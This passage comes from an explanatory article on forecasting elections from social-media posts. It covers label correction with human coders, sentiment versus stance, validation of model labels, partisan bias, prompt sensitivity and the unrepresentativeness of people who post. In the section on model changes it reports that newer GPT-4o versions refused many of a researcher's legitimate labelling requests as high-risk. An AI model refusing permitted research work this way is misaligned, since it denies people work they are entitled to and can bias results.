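All these corrections treat the human code as correct. In the cryptocurrency study, the model marked 23.3% of posts as educational, and the correction reduced this to 19.5%. Using only the first coder's judgements for the correction gave 12.7%, and using only the second coder's gave 24.0%. The choice of coder therefore changed the estimate by 11.3 percentage points, more than the 3.8 points by which the correction changed the model's figure.

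*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds an expert check on the human coders. Two coders label a random sample of texts, and an expert decides the correct labels for a random subset, which is more likely to include texts the coders disagreed on. The researchers use the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the texts the expert had labelled, as long as the coders' labels contained useful information.

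*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements instead of using human codes. That would be cheaper, but different language models can make the same mistakes. The three models in the audit *Two Wrongs, No Right* shared a bias towards neutral labels, so agreement between them would not have shown that they were right.

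In Chew and Williams's scheme, even the expert only decides which label fits the coding rules. They describe the target as the label the rules would produce, not as an objective truth about the text. For tweets, the corrected share is the one careful readers would have reached by reading all 100,000, and those readers may still not know how a tweet's author will vote.

### What the corrected share describes

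A 2023 post on a statistics blog, *using predictions from arbitrary models to get tighter confidence intervals*, describes how Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested their method on an election. They used a computer vision model to read images of ballots from San Francisco and estimated each candidate's share of the vote. Every image showed an actual vote, so correcting the model's reading errors was enough. Correcting the labels on tweets gives the share of support in the collected tweets, not the share of the vote.

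In the made-up election, the corrected estimate is 52.0% ± 2.4 points, which excludes the true result of 48%. If people coded 10,000 tweets instead of 1,000, the margin would shrink to about ±0.8 points, but the estimate would stay at 52%. The remaining 4-point error is selection bias, which the coders cannot measure because they only see tweets from people who post.

Correcting for people who don't post requires information about them. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses the same formula but takes the correcting sample from a human survey, weighted to match the population. The gap is then between a model's predictions and respondents' answers, instead of between two readings of a tweet. But this requires a conventional survey, which tweets were supposed to make unnecessary.

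## Whether a tweet's sentiment reveals a vote

Human coders can correct how a model labels tweets, but the forecaster still has to decide what the labels should measure. The word lists of 2010 measured sentiment, while an election forecast needs vote intention. The table shows three invented tweets about Senator Jones, who is running for re-election.

| Tweet | Sentiment | Stance on Jones | On election day the author |
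|---|---|---|---|
| "Dad died waiting for a hospital bed. Only Jones ever fought for that hospital." | Negative | For | Votes for Jones |
| "What a speech from Senator Jones! Proud to live here." | Positive | For | Cannot vote, not being a citizen |
| "Jones is a liar and a coward. The other guy is worse." | Negative | Against | Votes for Jones |

A forecaster who counts positive tweets as votes for Jones and negative tweets as votes against him gets all three tweets wrong. Labelling stance instead of sentiment corrects only the error on the tweet about the hospital.

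### Using sentiment in place of stance

Bestvater and Monroe (2023), in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, measured how often sentiment and stance differ in real texts. They coded tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration, and about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, which became bitter after Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexual assault. They also used answers from a national survey that asked people what in American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried. For answers that mentioned Trump, the emotion in the question indicated the sentiment, and whether the respondent separately reported approving of him indicated the stance.

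The percentages below come from their counts.

| Texts about | Number | Positive in tone | In favour | Tone matches stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Women's March | 19,612 | 70.0% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| Trump | 7,146 | 42.7% | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Kavanaugh | 3,660 | 24.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% |

No model produced these labels, so the table shows how well a perfect sentiment tool would measure support. It would put support for Kavanaugh at 25% instead of 54%, because people on both sides were angry. Most of the negative tweets about the Women's March (63%) came from supporters attacking the new government. For Trump, the estimate is only 3 points off, even though tone and stance differ in almost a quarter of the answers. His opponents wrote 967 positive answers and his supporters wrote 747 negative ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

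A model that was better at recognising sentiment was no better at identifying stance. Bestvater and Monroe trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise sentiment in the Kavanaugh tweets. It scored 0.95 out of 1 on sentiment but 0.58 on stance, about the same as a simple word list. When they trained it on stance instead, it scored 0.94 on stance. According to the human stance labels, support for Kavanaugh rose steeply with how conservative a tweet's author was. The sentiment model's labels showed no relationship with the author's ideology. A researcher using them to measure support would have concluded that conservatives disliked Kavanaugh as much as liberals did.

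A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by prompting a large language model for stance rather than sentiment. Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, tested this partly on 126 tweets that mentioned both Biden and Trump. They found that large language models could separate the author's stance on each man, and that the models did best after extra training on hand-coded examples. A model prompted for stance can still label sentiment. In *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (2025), researchers asked a small model for each reply's stance towards the tweet it answered, and the model sometimes gave the reply's mood, such as "happy" instead of "happy for them". *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists implied stance among the remaining difficulties.

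### Attention without support

Many tweets that name a party express no preference. Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, argue that such tweets measure attention to politics, which only sometimes goes together with support. A party gets attention for a scandal as well as for a success. This could explain why counting mentions worked in some elections and failed in others.

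They tested the idea on the 2013 German federal election. From 1 July to election day on 22 September, they collected tweets by people who had set Twitter's display language to German. Of these tweets, 344,520 named at least one of eight parties. Some users added a plus or minus sign to a party's hashtag, as in "#cdu+", to show whether they were for or against it. These hashtags are unusually good evidence of stance because the users labelled their own tweets.

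The next table compares each party's votes with its share of all mentions and its share of the positive hashtags. Both shares are calculated from the published counts. The AfD was then a new party opposed to the euro.

| Party | Vote | Mentions | Positive hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 34.1% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| SPD | 25.7% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| Left | 8.6% | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| Greens | 8.4% | 7.8% | 1.1% |
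| CSU | 7.4% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| FDP | 4.8% | 16.6% | 3.6% |
| AfD | 4.7% | 10.1% | 40.3% |
| Pirates | 2.2% | 14.0% | 37.6% |

Estimates of the parties' vote shares based on mentions were off by an average of 7.4 points, and those based on positive hashtags were off by about 17. The AfD and the Pirates together received 78% of the positive hashtags but only 7% of the vote. People also coded 6,479 tweets for sentiment, and estimates based on the positive ones were off by about 13 points. Simply assuming a repeat of the 2009 result would have been off by 3.6 points, and the polls were off by 1.1.

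A forecast that used the tweeters' stance was less accurate than one that counted every mention. Much of this is selection bias, because the people who used these hashtags were unlike the electorate. Counting tweets instead of people was also partly responsible, since 1,010 accounts posted the AfD's 24,845 positive hashtags, about 25 each.

The FDP shows most clearly how attention differs from support. It received more mentions than the CDU, which won seven times as many votes. Its mentions jumped on 15 September, when it failed to win seats in the Bavarian state parliament. They stayed high while people speculated that it would also drop out of the federal parliament, which it did a week later. On a typical day, 319 tweets contained an FDP hashtag, but on the busiest day 10,323 did. Mentions of the two largest parties rose sharply on 1 September, the day of the televised debate between their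 leaders.

Daily Twitter mentions had no consistent relationship with the polls. The Greens' polling trend fell from about 14.5% to 10% over the campaign, while their share of hashtag mentions rose from about 4.5% to 7%.

Jungherr and colleagues give stronger evidence that mentions do not measure support than that they measure attention. They matched the busiest days with well-known events, but did not compare the counts with an independent measure of public attention. They also acknowledge that they studied one uneventful campaign, in a country where few people used Twitter. The polls hardly moved, so there was little change for tweets to track. Attention may follow support more closely in two-party races. DiGrazia and colleagues found that American House candidates with more mentions tended to win more votes.

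### Asking the authors

A researcher has to ask a tweet's author to find out whether a label describes them. Joseph and colleagues could do this because 14% of the people in a large American survey had volunteered their Twitter handles. Five of the researchers read 1,372 tweets about Trump, masks, vaccines or lockdowns by 1,129 of these people and judged each author's stance. They then looked up how the same people had answered the survey in 2020 and early 2021.

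Excluding undecided people, more than 90% of the Twitter users the coders judged to be Trump supporters had told the survey that they would vote for him or had already done so. But about 25% of those judged to be his opponents had said the same.

That 25% does not apply directly to an election, because the researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of Biden voters, Trump voters and undecided people. The coders recognised nearly all the Biden voters, so in such a sample 25% means that they mistook about a third of the Trump voters for opponents of Trump. Among all the survey respondents with usable handles and answers, 60% chose Biden and 32% chose Trump. With the same error rates, the coders would have put Trump's share of the two-candidate vote at about 23% instead of 35%. This is a rough calculation from a few hundred tweets, but a 12-point error is far larger than a typical polling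 error.

Changes of mind between the survey and the tweet can explain only some of the mismatches, because people who took the survey twice repeated their answer more often than their tweets matched it, even when the same amount of time had passed. On Trump, masks and vaccines, most mismatches also made people appear more liberal in their tweets than in the survey. Joseph and colleagues suggest that Twitter's left-leaning users may have influenced which opinions people were willing to post. Alternatively, some respondents may have given somebody else's handle, and on a left-leaning platform a wrong handle would more often make a Trump voter look like an opponent than the reverse.

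The coders almost never identified undecided respondents, a category that included the 8% who did not know how they would vote or had voted. Joseph and colleagues conclude that people seem to tweet about a subject only once they have made up their minds. If so, a forecaster reading tweets in September will miss many of the voters who could still change the result.

Checking a model against human coders would not reveal these errors. Joseph's coders agreed on almost every tweet when both were very confident, but they were reading the same words. If a tweet's author is joking or hiding a preference, two careful readers can make the same mistake, and a model that repeats it will score well. Correcting the model's total with human codes would move Trump's share towards the coders' 23% rather than the true 35%.

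Few studies make this check. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* explains that representative panels, voter registration records and large surveys are expensive and inaccessible to many researchers. Voter records do allow larger tests, because several American states record each voter's party registration. Yang, Imouza and colleagues (2026), in *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic*, matched more than 30,000 Twitter users by name and county to the voter records of five states and Washington DC.

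They had trained one program to recognise Democrats and Republicans from their profile descriptions, and another to recognise them from their tweets.

| Program reads | Score on the researchers' own labels (out of 100) | Accuracy against voter records |
|---|---|---|
| Profile descriptions | about 97 | 74.4% |
| Tweets | about 93 | 73.4% |

Always answering "Democrat" would have been right for 65% of the matched users who belonged to either party. The program that classified tweets was also trained on labels from the program that classified profiles, so its score of 93 mainly shows that the two programs' labels agreed.

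Labelling errors explain only part of the gap. Yang and colleagues may have matched some users to a stranger with the same name, and people can stay registered with a party they no longer support. The result for profiles suggests that these problems matter a good deal. The program read profile descriptions containing words such as "conservative" or "Biden", and it seems unlikely that a quarter of the people who describe themselves this way support the other party. The true accuracy is therefore probably above 74%, but these data don't show by how much.

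### Reading the whole account

Cerina and Duch avoid several of these problems by labelling whole accounts for vote intention. If the user who praised Jones's speech has also complained about a green card application, the model can infer that they cannot vote. If the user who called Jones a liar later writes about "holding my nose" in the voting booth, the model can count a vote for Jones. Joseph's coders had only one tweet per person on each subject. A model with 40 tweets per person might have corrected some of their mistakes, but nobody has tested this on those accounts.

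The approach is least convincing for people who never post about politics. Cerina's 2024 polls included people like Carol, the invented nurse who posts about football. The best evidence on whether a model can guess such a person's politics comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They gave GPT-4o, the model Cerina used in 2024, arguments from the website Debate.org, where 3,511 users had declared themselves Democrats or Republicans.

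GPT-4o scored 0.685 at identifying users' parties from their debates outside the politics section, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The site had almost equal numbers of users from each party, so GPT-4o was right about roughly 69% of them. The score was 0.750 for debates about politics and 0.742 for those about religion, but lower for sports, music, fashion and films. On Reddit, the score from non-political comments was 0.799, but the researchers had inferred each person's party from comments that other users of a Republican or Democratic forum had liked, rather than from the person's own statement.

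These scores are impressive for texts that do not discuss politics directly, but they are too low for a poll. Suppose a model correctly labels 68.5% of A's supporters and 68.5% of everyone else. By the formula for sensitivity and specificity, a group in which 60% support A will appear to have 53.7% supporting A, and a real swing of 4 points will appear as 1.5. The national total may still look reasonable in a close race, but differences between groups and changes during the campaign will shrink by almost two thirds.

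A forecaster could keep only the accounts that the model classifies with high confidence. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where its confidence was lowest, and scored above 0.8 on those where it was highest. But this filter would remove many of the people who seldom discuss politics. Even Lee's test leaves out people with no interest in politics, since everyone in it had declared a party or joined a partisan forum. It also tested party, not vote intention, and a lifelong Democrat may not vote.

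People who post for an audience cause a different problem, because they give the model plenty of misleading evidence. For example, a teacher who votes for Trump might post only criticism of him because her colleagues follow her on X. The model would infer the wrong vote from one of her tweets, and reading 40 would make it more certain. It would probably also get her previous vote wrong, so weighting by past vote could not correct the mistake.

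If such people were equally common on both sides, their effects would partly cancel. Joseph's results suggest that in 2020 more of them were Trump voters, so labels would have understated his support. Those tweets were posted before Twitter became X. If its users now feel more pressure to hide liberal opinions than conservative ones, labels could instead overstate conservative support. To find out, researchers would have to ask a new sample of X users how they intend to vote.

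## How accurately language models label political posts

Few researchers can ask the people who wrote a set of tweets how they voted, so most compare a language model's labels with those of human coders. This comparison measures how closely the model's interpretation of the tweets matches a person's.

### Checking a model against people

The check starts with a codebook, which gives the rules for assigning each label, with examples and borderline cases. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same texts under two competing definitions of concepts such as hate speech and terrorism. For all six concepts, switching definitions changed more labels on average than rewording one of them. Two forecasters can therefore get different results from the same tweets if only one counts "I suppose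 it has to be Jones" as support.

At least two people should then label a random sample independently, because their disagreements show how clear the labelling rules are. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about the Israel-Gaza war, found that a model's labels matched human labels 87% of the time. But one person did all the human labelling, so the figure may partly reflect how that person read the posts.

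Overall accuracy can hide errors that favour one party. Suppose people have coded 1,000 tweets, 700 as Democratic and 300 as Republican, and three models each make 100 mistakes.

| Model | Democratic tweets labelled correctly | Republican tweets labelled correctly | Accuracy | Kappa | Republican share from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 650 of 700 | 250 of 300 | 90% | 0.76 | 30% |
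| Favours Democrats | 700 of 700 | 200 of 300 | 90% | 0.74 | 20% |
| Favours Republicans | 600 of 700 | 300 of 300 | 90% | 0.78 | 40% |

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement by chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the even-handed model had assigned its 700 Democratic and 300 Republican labels at random, it would still have matched the coders on about 58% of the tweets. It matched them on 90%, which is 32 points above chance out of a possible 42, so its kappa is 0.76.

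Kappa is nearly the same for all three models, and it is highest for the one that overstates the Republican share by 10 points. A researcher has to check the error rates for each party separately to find this bias.

A researcher also has to decide how accurate a model must be. People do not agree perfectly either, so a model with a kappa of 0.76 might be better or worse than another human coder. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares models with human coders directly. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one of them, say Ann, and checks for each item whether Ann or the model agrees better with the others. If the model and the others all marked a tweet as supporting Jones but Ann marked it neutral, the model wins that tweet.

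The test repeats this comparison for every coder. Because a model costs less than a person, it can do slightly worse than a coder and still win. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders. Calderon and his co-authors tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea in *AltRA-Test* for projects in which different people label different items. Their version takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while two versions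 of GPT-5.6 passed on 8 and 9 of 17.

Some evidence suggests that the test picks out the right models. One of the datasets, a set of images, also had official answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

None of the text datasets was about support for parties or candidates. Because the results depended heavily on the task, a forecaster would have to run the test on election tweets. About 100 items are often enough for this test, but 100 random tweets would include only about five from supporters of a party with 5% support, too few to measure the model's errors on them.

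A model can also pass because it shares the coders' bias. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of coders with different views and found that a model that followed the larger group usually passed. If most coders are Democrats and read ambiguous tweets as attacks on Trump, a model that makes the same mistake will look like a good replacement for them.

### From ChatGPT to current models

Early tests were encouraging. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT could outperform crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, on several political labelling tasks. Törnberg (2023) reported a similar advantage in judging the partisanship of tweets. Pangakis and colleagues (2023) found that performance varied from task to task. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right*, they concluded that researchers should validate each task separately. These findings are compatible because a model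 can beat crowd workers on one task and do badly on another.

Griswold and colleagues provide some of the most relevant evidence for elections, because they tested ways to measure stance towards Biden and Trump in tweets from around the 2020 election. Two people scored ordinary users' tweets from −1 (against the candidate) to +1 (in favour) and agreed closely (0.85 out of 1). Without extra training, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the average of the two coders' scores. One word list was useless for scoring stance towards Biden in tweets that mentioned both men, where its scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the coders' scores.

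These correlations show that GPT-4o ranked the tweets much as people did, but they cannot rule out partisan bias. Scoring every tweet 0.2 points too favourably towards Biden would not change the correlations.

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations that people had labelled as in favour of something, against it or neutral. The table shows how often each model's label matched the human one.

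| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 79% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 75% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on labelled examples | 79% | 61% |

Neither collection was designed to test models on election tweets. The researchers also turned off the first four models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what these models can do. Even so, an older and much smaller model matched GPT-5.6 on the English texts after training on labelled examples. A forecaster who already has labelled tweets may therefore not need the most expensive model.

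The kind of mistake matters more to a forecaster than the overall error rate. GPT-5.6 made about 655 mistakes on the Chinese conversations, but it confused support with opposition in only 35 of them. In the others, either the model or the human coders chose neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 made about 710 mistakes and confused the two sides in 101 of them. On these texts, the stronger models could usually tell which side a person was on, but they often disagreed with the human coders about whether the person had taken a side.

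### Labels for whole accounts

Cerina and Duch found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-3.5's labels for whole accounts with those of crowd workers. The table shows how both labelled the 2020 vote of 3,537 accounts, with the crowd workers' labels in rows and GPT-3.5's in columns.

| Crowd workers' label | Democrat | Republican | Other party | Stays at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
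| Democrat | 1,906 | 50 | 7 | 234 | 2,197 |
| Republican | 40 | 864 | 6 | 59 | 969 |
| Other party | 3 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 17 |
| Stays at home | 185 | 95 | 3 | 71 | 354 |
| Total | 2,134 | 1,009 | 28 | 366 | 3,537 |

The model's labels matched the crowd workers' for 81% of the accounts (kappa 0.64). Where both chose a major party, they chose the same one 97% of the time. But of the 354 people whom the crowd workers expected not to vote, the model gave the same label to only 71 (20%). It would have matched about 37 by chance.

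The totals don't show this disagreement because they are similar: the crowd workers labelled 354 people as non-voters and the model labelled 366. But the model labelled 280 of the crowd workers' 354 non-voters as Democrats or Republicans, and 293 of their Democrats and Republicans as non-voters. Comparing only the totals would therefore make the model seem better at recognising non-voters than it was.

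Nobody knows how these people voted, so the figures measure agreement between the model and the crowd workers rather than accuracy. The crowd workers may have been wrong more often than the model. When Cerina and Duch estimated each state's turnout from the crowd workers' labels, their estimates were about 7 percentage points too low on average. It is also possible that neither the workers nor the model could do the task, because people seldom tweet that they are not going to vote.

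The model and the crowd workers disagreed more about who the account owners were. To measure this, Cerina and Duch imagined, as a benchmark, two people who agree closely, with a kappa of 0.8. They then estimated how the make-up of a sample of 1,000 accounts would change if GPT-3.5 replaced one of those two people.

| Characteristic | Change per 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|
| Household income of $100,000 or more | +590 |
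| Aged 45 to 64 | +462 |
| Aged 18 to 44 | −402 |
| College degree | +183 |
| Voted Democratic in 2016 | −264 |
| Did not vote in 2016 | +190 |

The model moved more than half the sample into the top income band. The errors on the 2016 vote may be more damaging, because past vote is the most useful characteristic for weighting. Cerina cites earlier work with Duch as showing that language models are at least as capable as humans at this task. The comparison with crowd workers is weaker evidence, because it mainly rules out that GPT-3.5 ignored the accounts and guessed.

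### How wrong demographics spoil the weights

If the model puts people in the wrong demographic groups, the group estimates that weighting relies on will be wrong, even if the model labels every vote correctly.

Suppose that 40% of voters have a degree, and that candidate A has the support of 40% of graduates and 55% of everyone else. A's true share is 49%. If 600 of 1,000 accounts on X belong to graduates, A's unweighted share is 46%. Weighting the accounts by education brings it back to 49% if the labels are correct.

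Now suppose the model infers people's education partly from their politics. It labels a quarter of the graduates who support A as non-graduates, and a quarter of the non-graduates who oppose A as graduates.

| Education labels | A's support among "graduates" | A's support among "non-graduates" | Weighted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 240 of 600 (40.0%) | 220 of 400 (55.0%) | 49.0% |
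| Guessed partly from politics | 180 of 585 (30.8%) | 280 of 415 (67.5%) | 52.8% |

The weighted estimate is now 3.8 points too high, further from the truth than the unweighted figure. Cerina left education out of PoSSUM's weights because he suspected this kind of error. Errors unrelated to politics usually do less harm. They make the groups look more alike than they are, so weighting corrects too little.

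### Political bias in the labels

Adding a party's name to a text can change how a model labels it. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". They had four models label each statement as positive, negative or neutral, first without a party name and then with each of four parties' names added.

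Adding the name of the Greens raised the chance of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party raised the chance of a negative label by 17.2 points. The name of the centre-left Social Democrats also raised the chance of a positive label, by 6.7 points, whereas an earlier experiment with human coders had found an effect only for the Greens and the Freedom Party. The effects were also larger for the models than for people. In an analysis matching the one for the human coders, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 45.6 points for the models, compared with 22 points for people.

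Taking the party into account is often sensible, because the same vague promise can mean different things from different parties. But it could hide people who are about to switch sides, whom a forecaster most needs to find. If someone whose profile mentions the Republican Party writes an ambiguous tweet about Trump, a model that relies on the party name may label it as support, even though the writer may be a disappointed Republican.

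A model can also err by labelling too many tweets as neutral. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three small models on 280 tweets about legalising abortion, 67.5% of which were opposed. With a plain prompt, the models underestimated the share of opposed tweets by 24 to 40 percentage points, mostly because of this error. The ratio between the two sides stays the same if a model mislabels the same proportion of each side's tweets as neutral, but if it mislabels a larger proportion of one side's, the other side will look more popular.

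Accuracy can also differ between candidates. Griswold and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores for tweets by members of Congress with each member's party, assuming that members praise their own party's candidate and criticise the other. The correlation was 0.89 for tweets about Trump and 0.80 for tweets about Biden. For ordinary users, the difference between candidates could have been due to chance.

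*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of the political stance of chatbots' answers, used the majority label of three models, one each from China, Europe and the United States, because "a model's own leanings are inseparable from its labels". The three agreed closely, at 0.91 on a scale similar to kappa. Using three models reduces the risk that one company's choices determine the result, but models can share a bias, as the three in the abortion test did.

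### Sarcasm and other languages

Sarcasm is hard to label partly because people disagree about it. In the irony dataset that Omar and colleagues used, agreement between people was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing one of the three human labels with GPT-5.6's gave 0.21 or 0.22, depending on the version, while using labels from two small Llama models lowered agreement to almost zero. GPT-5.6 was therefore about as consistent with the other coders as a person, which is a low standard when people agree so little.

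In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, three small models scored between 0.62 and 0.80 out of 1 at recognising ironic tweets. Griswold and colleagues did not test sarcastic tweets separately, so GPT-4o could have labelled them poorly despite its good overall results. Such errors would bias a forecast if one candidate's supporters were more sarcastic than the other's.

Models can do well in languages other than English. *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023) found that they could match human coders on policy documents, including ones in other languages. But tweets are less formal than policy documents and full of slang and allusions. *Analyzing public sentiment in Iranian presidential elections on Twitter* (Askarizade and Davoodijam) compared four models on 500 Persian tweets about the 2024 election that people had labelled for sentiment. DeepSeek-V3 did best, even though the researchers had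 given GPT-4 extra training on Persian texts. They note that its lead reflects better performance on the most common categories, so its score is a weaker guide to how well it labels rare ones.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the models from DeepSeek and Qwen were about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5 on English texts but did much worse on Chinese conversations. Both come from Chinese companies, so unfamiliarity with Chinese probably doesn't explain the gap. The conversations may have been harder because the model has to work out who is replying to whom. "Exactly!" can express support or opposition, depending on the message before it. A forecaster who collects replies on X without the tweets they answer will have the same problem.

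### Changing the prompt

Two prompts that mean the same to a person can produce different labels. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that wording mattered most for tasks that require interpretation, and less for those that depend on outside knowledge. This suggests that rewording a prompt would change labels for a senator's party less than labels for whether a joke about her is hostile. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that the quality of labels depends especially on how much context the prompt contains and how it is organised.

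The abortion tweets show how much a prompt can change a total. *Two Wrongs, No Right* compared a plain prompt with one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a labelling function instead of an assistant, and one that let the model reason briefly before answering. The true share of opposed tweets was 67.5%.

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
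| Safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Brief reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

Mistral's estimates differ by up to 16.8 points. Reasoning made Mistral's estimates more accurate but Qwen's less accurate, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another. Every estimate is also too low. Taking the most common label from several prompts, as Cerina did for votes in 2024, makes the result depend less on one wording but cannot remove an error that all the prompts share.

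### When a model changes or disappears

The same model can give different labels when a researcher reruns it with the same prompt. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran each of their models ten times at the setting that should make its answers most predictable. The Llama models gave almost identical labels every time, but the agreement between GPT-3.5's runs was only 0.78. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026), the model Gemma 4 had consistent but mediocre scores of 0.513, 0.512 and 0.514 out of 1 in three runs on political advertising.

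Differences over longer periods can be larger. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe a study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) that repeated the same tasks with the same models over several months. The labels changed enough to affect the statistical conclusions, except those from a Llama model run on the researchers' own computer, which varied less than human coders' labels did. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison with people was uneven because it set several different models against a single pool of crowd workers.

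Companies can change a model without telling its users. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI's model names ending in "latest" refer to whatever version is newest. Recording the exact version helps, but *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that older models can still be hard to recover. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) states that once a company withdraws a model, nobody can guarantee that its successor will behave the same way.

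PoSSUM shows that a newer model can even be unusable for a task that an older model can do. The newer versions of GPT-4o refused too many of Cerina's requests in 2024 because they treated some of his inputs as high-risk. Switching to one of them and accepting the refusals would have added a new source of selection bias, because a model may refuse more often for some kinds of people than for others. He avoided this by keeping the older version, but that tied the method to a model that OpenAI can withdraw.

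Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep. They also suggest counting a replication as successful if its results fall within a range set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average, rather than requiring identical labels. A forecaster who has to change models between elections would be safest keeping the old tweets and a human-coded sample of them. Running the new model on both would show how much of an apparent change in opinion comes from the change of model.

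## How people who post about politics differ from voters

Even accurate labels describe only the people whose tweets researchers collect, and few American voters are among them. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,022 adults between February and June 2025, and Dallas Express reports that 21% of them used X. Pew's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* reports that, in a 2024 survey, 65% of X users said they do not post there at all, and another 11% post but never about politics. The table applies the 2024 shares to the 2025 figure.

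| Stage | Out of 1,000 American adults |
|---|---|
| Use X | 210 |
| Post on X | 74 |
| Post about politics at least a little | 50 |
| Post about politics more than a little | 29 |

A search for political tweets can therefore reach about one adult in twenty, and fewer in any single month, since some of these people seldom post.

Privacy settings exclude only a few more people. Pew Research Center checked the accounts of 1,026 survey respondents in 2021 for *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* and found that 89% were public. Among users who thought their account was private or weren't sure, 83% had a public one. So some people in these datasets don't know that strangers can read their tweets.

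### People with an account

Mellon and Prosser (2017) used the British Election Study, a random-sample survey, to compare British users of Twitter and Facebook with the rest of the population. The users were younger, better educated and more liberal, and they paid more attention to politics. They also differed in sex, turnout and vote choice. Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* reports that in the 2015 vote, Twitter users favoured Labour by 37% to 31%, while everyone else favoured the Conservatives by 38% to 31%.

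Mellon and Prosser then compared users and non-users of the same age, sex and education, and found no statistically significant political differences. This is encouraging for efforts to correct a Twitter sample by weighting, because the census records all three characteristics. But the comparison covers everyone with an account, including those who never post, and a survey of ordinary size can miss a difference of several points. The gap between users and non-users had also widened by the 2017 election, perhaps partly because age divided British voters more sharply that year.

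### People who write about politics

For *Political discussions on Twitter during elections*, Barberá and Rivero (2014) collected every tweet that named one of the two main candidates in the 70 days before the Spanish election of 2011 and the American election of 2012. The total was nearly 70 million, according to their full paper, *Understanding the political representativeness of Twitter users*. They then estimated the sex, location and ideology of 12,000 Spanish and 50,000 American users.

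Most of these users were men, and city residents were overrepresented. In both the United States and Spain, users divided almost evenly between left and right, but those furthest from the centre wrote the most. American conservatives were more active than liberals, so counting tweets would have made the country look more conservative than counting accounts. In Spain, the two sides sent about the same number of tweets, but conservatives retweeted much more, so the result would have depended on whether the researcher counted retweets.

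Campaign events also changed how much a few very active users dominated the discussion. Barberá and Rivero raise the possibility that people who tweet about politics are an informed minority who later influence everyone else, in which case their tweets could be an early sign of public opinion.

Other studies also found that a minority of users writes much of what is posted. Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adult users produced 97% of tweets between June and September 2021. The typical user in this group posted 65 times a month, while the typical user in the other three quarters did not post at all. In the German data from 2009, heavy users wrote 23.1% of the messages and very heavy users 21.2%, about 44% in total. Tumasjan and colleagues concluded that a small number of heavy users dominated the debate.

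Older people write most of the political tweets on Twitter. Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022) examined a year of tweets by a representative sample of American users, ending in May 2021. People aged 50 and over made up 24% of the users but produced 78% of the political tweets, so on average they each wrote about eleven times as many as younger users. A forecast based on counting accounts is therefore likely to include too many young people, but one based on counting political tweets relies mostly on older people, and an age correction designed for the first would make the second less accurate.

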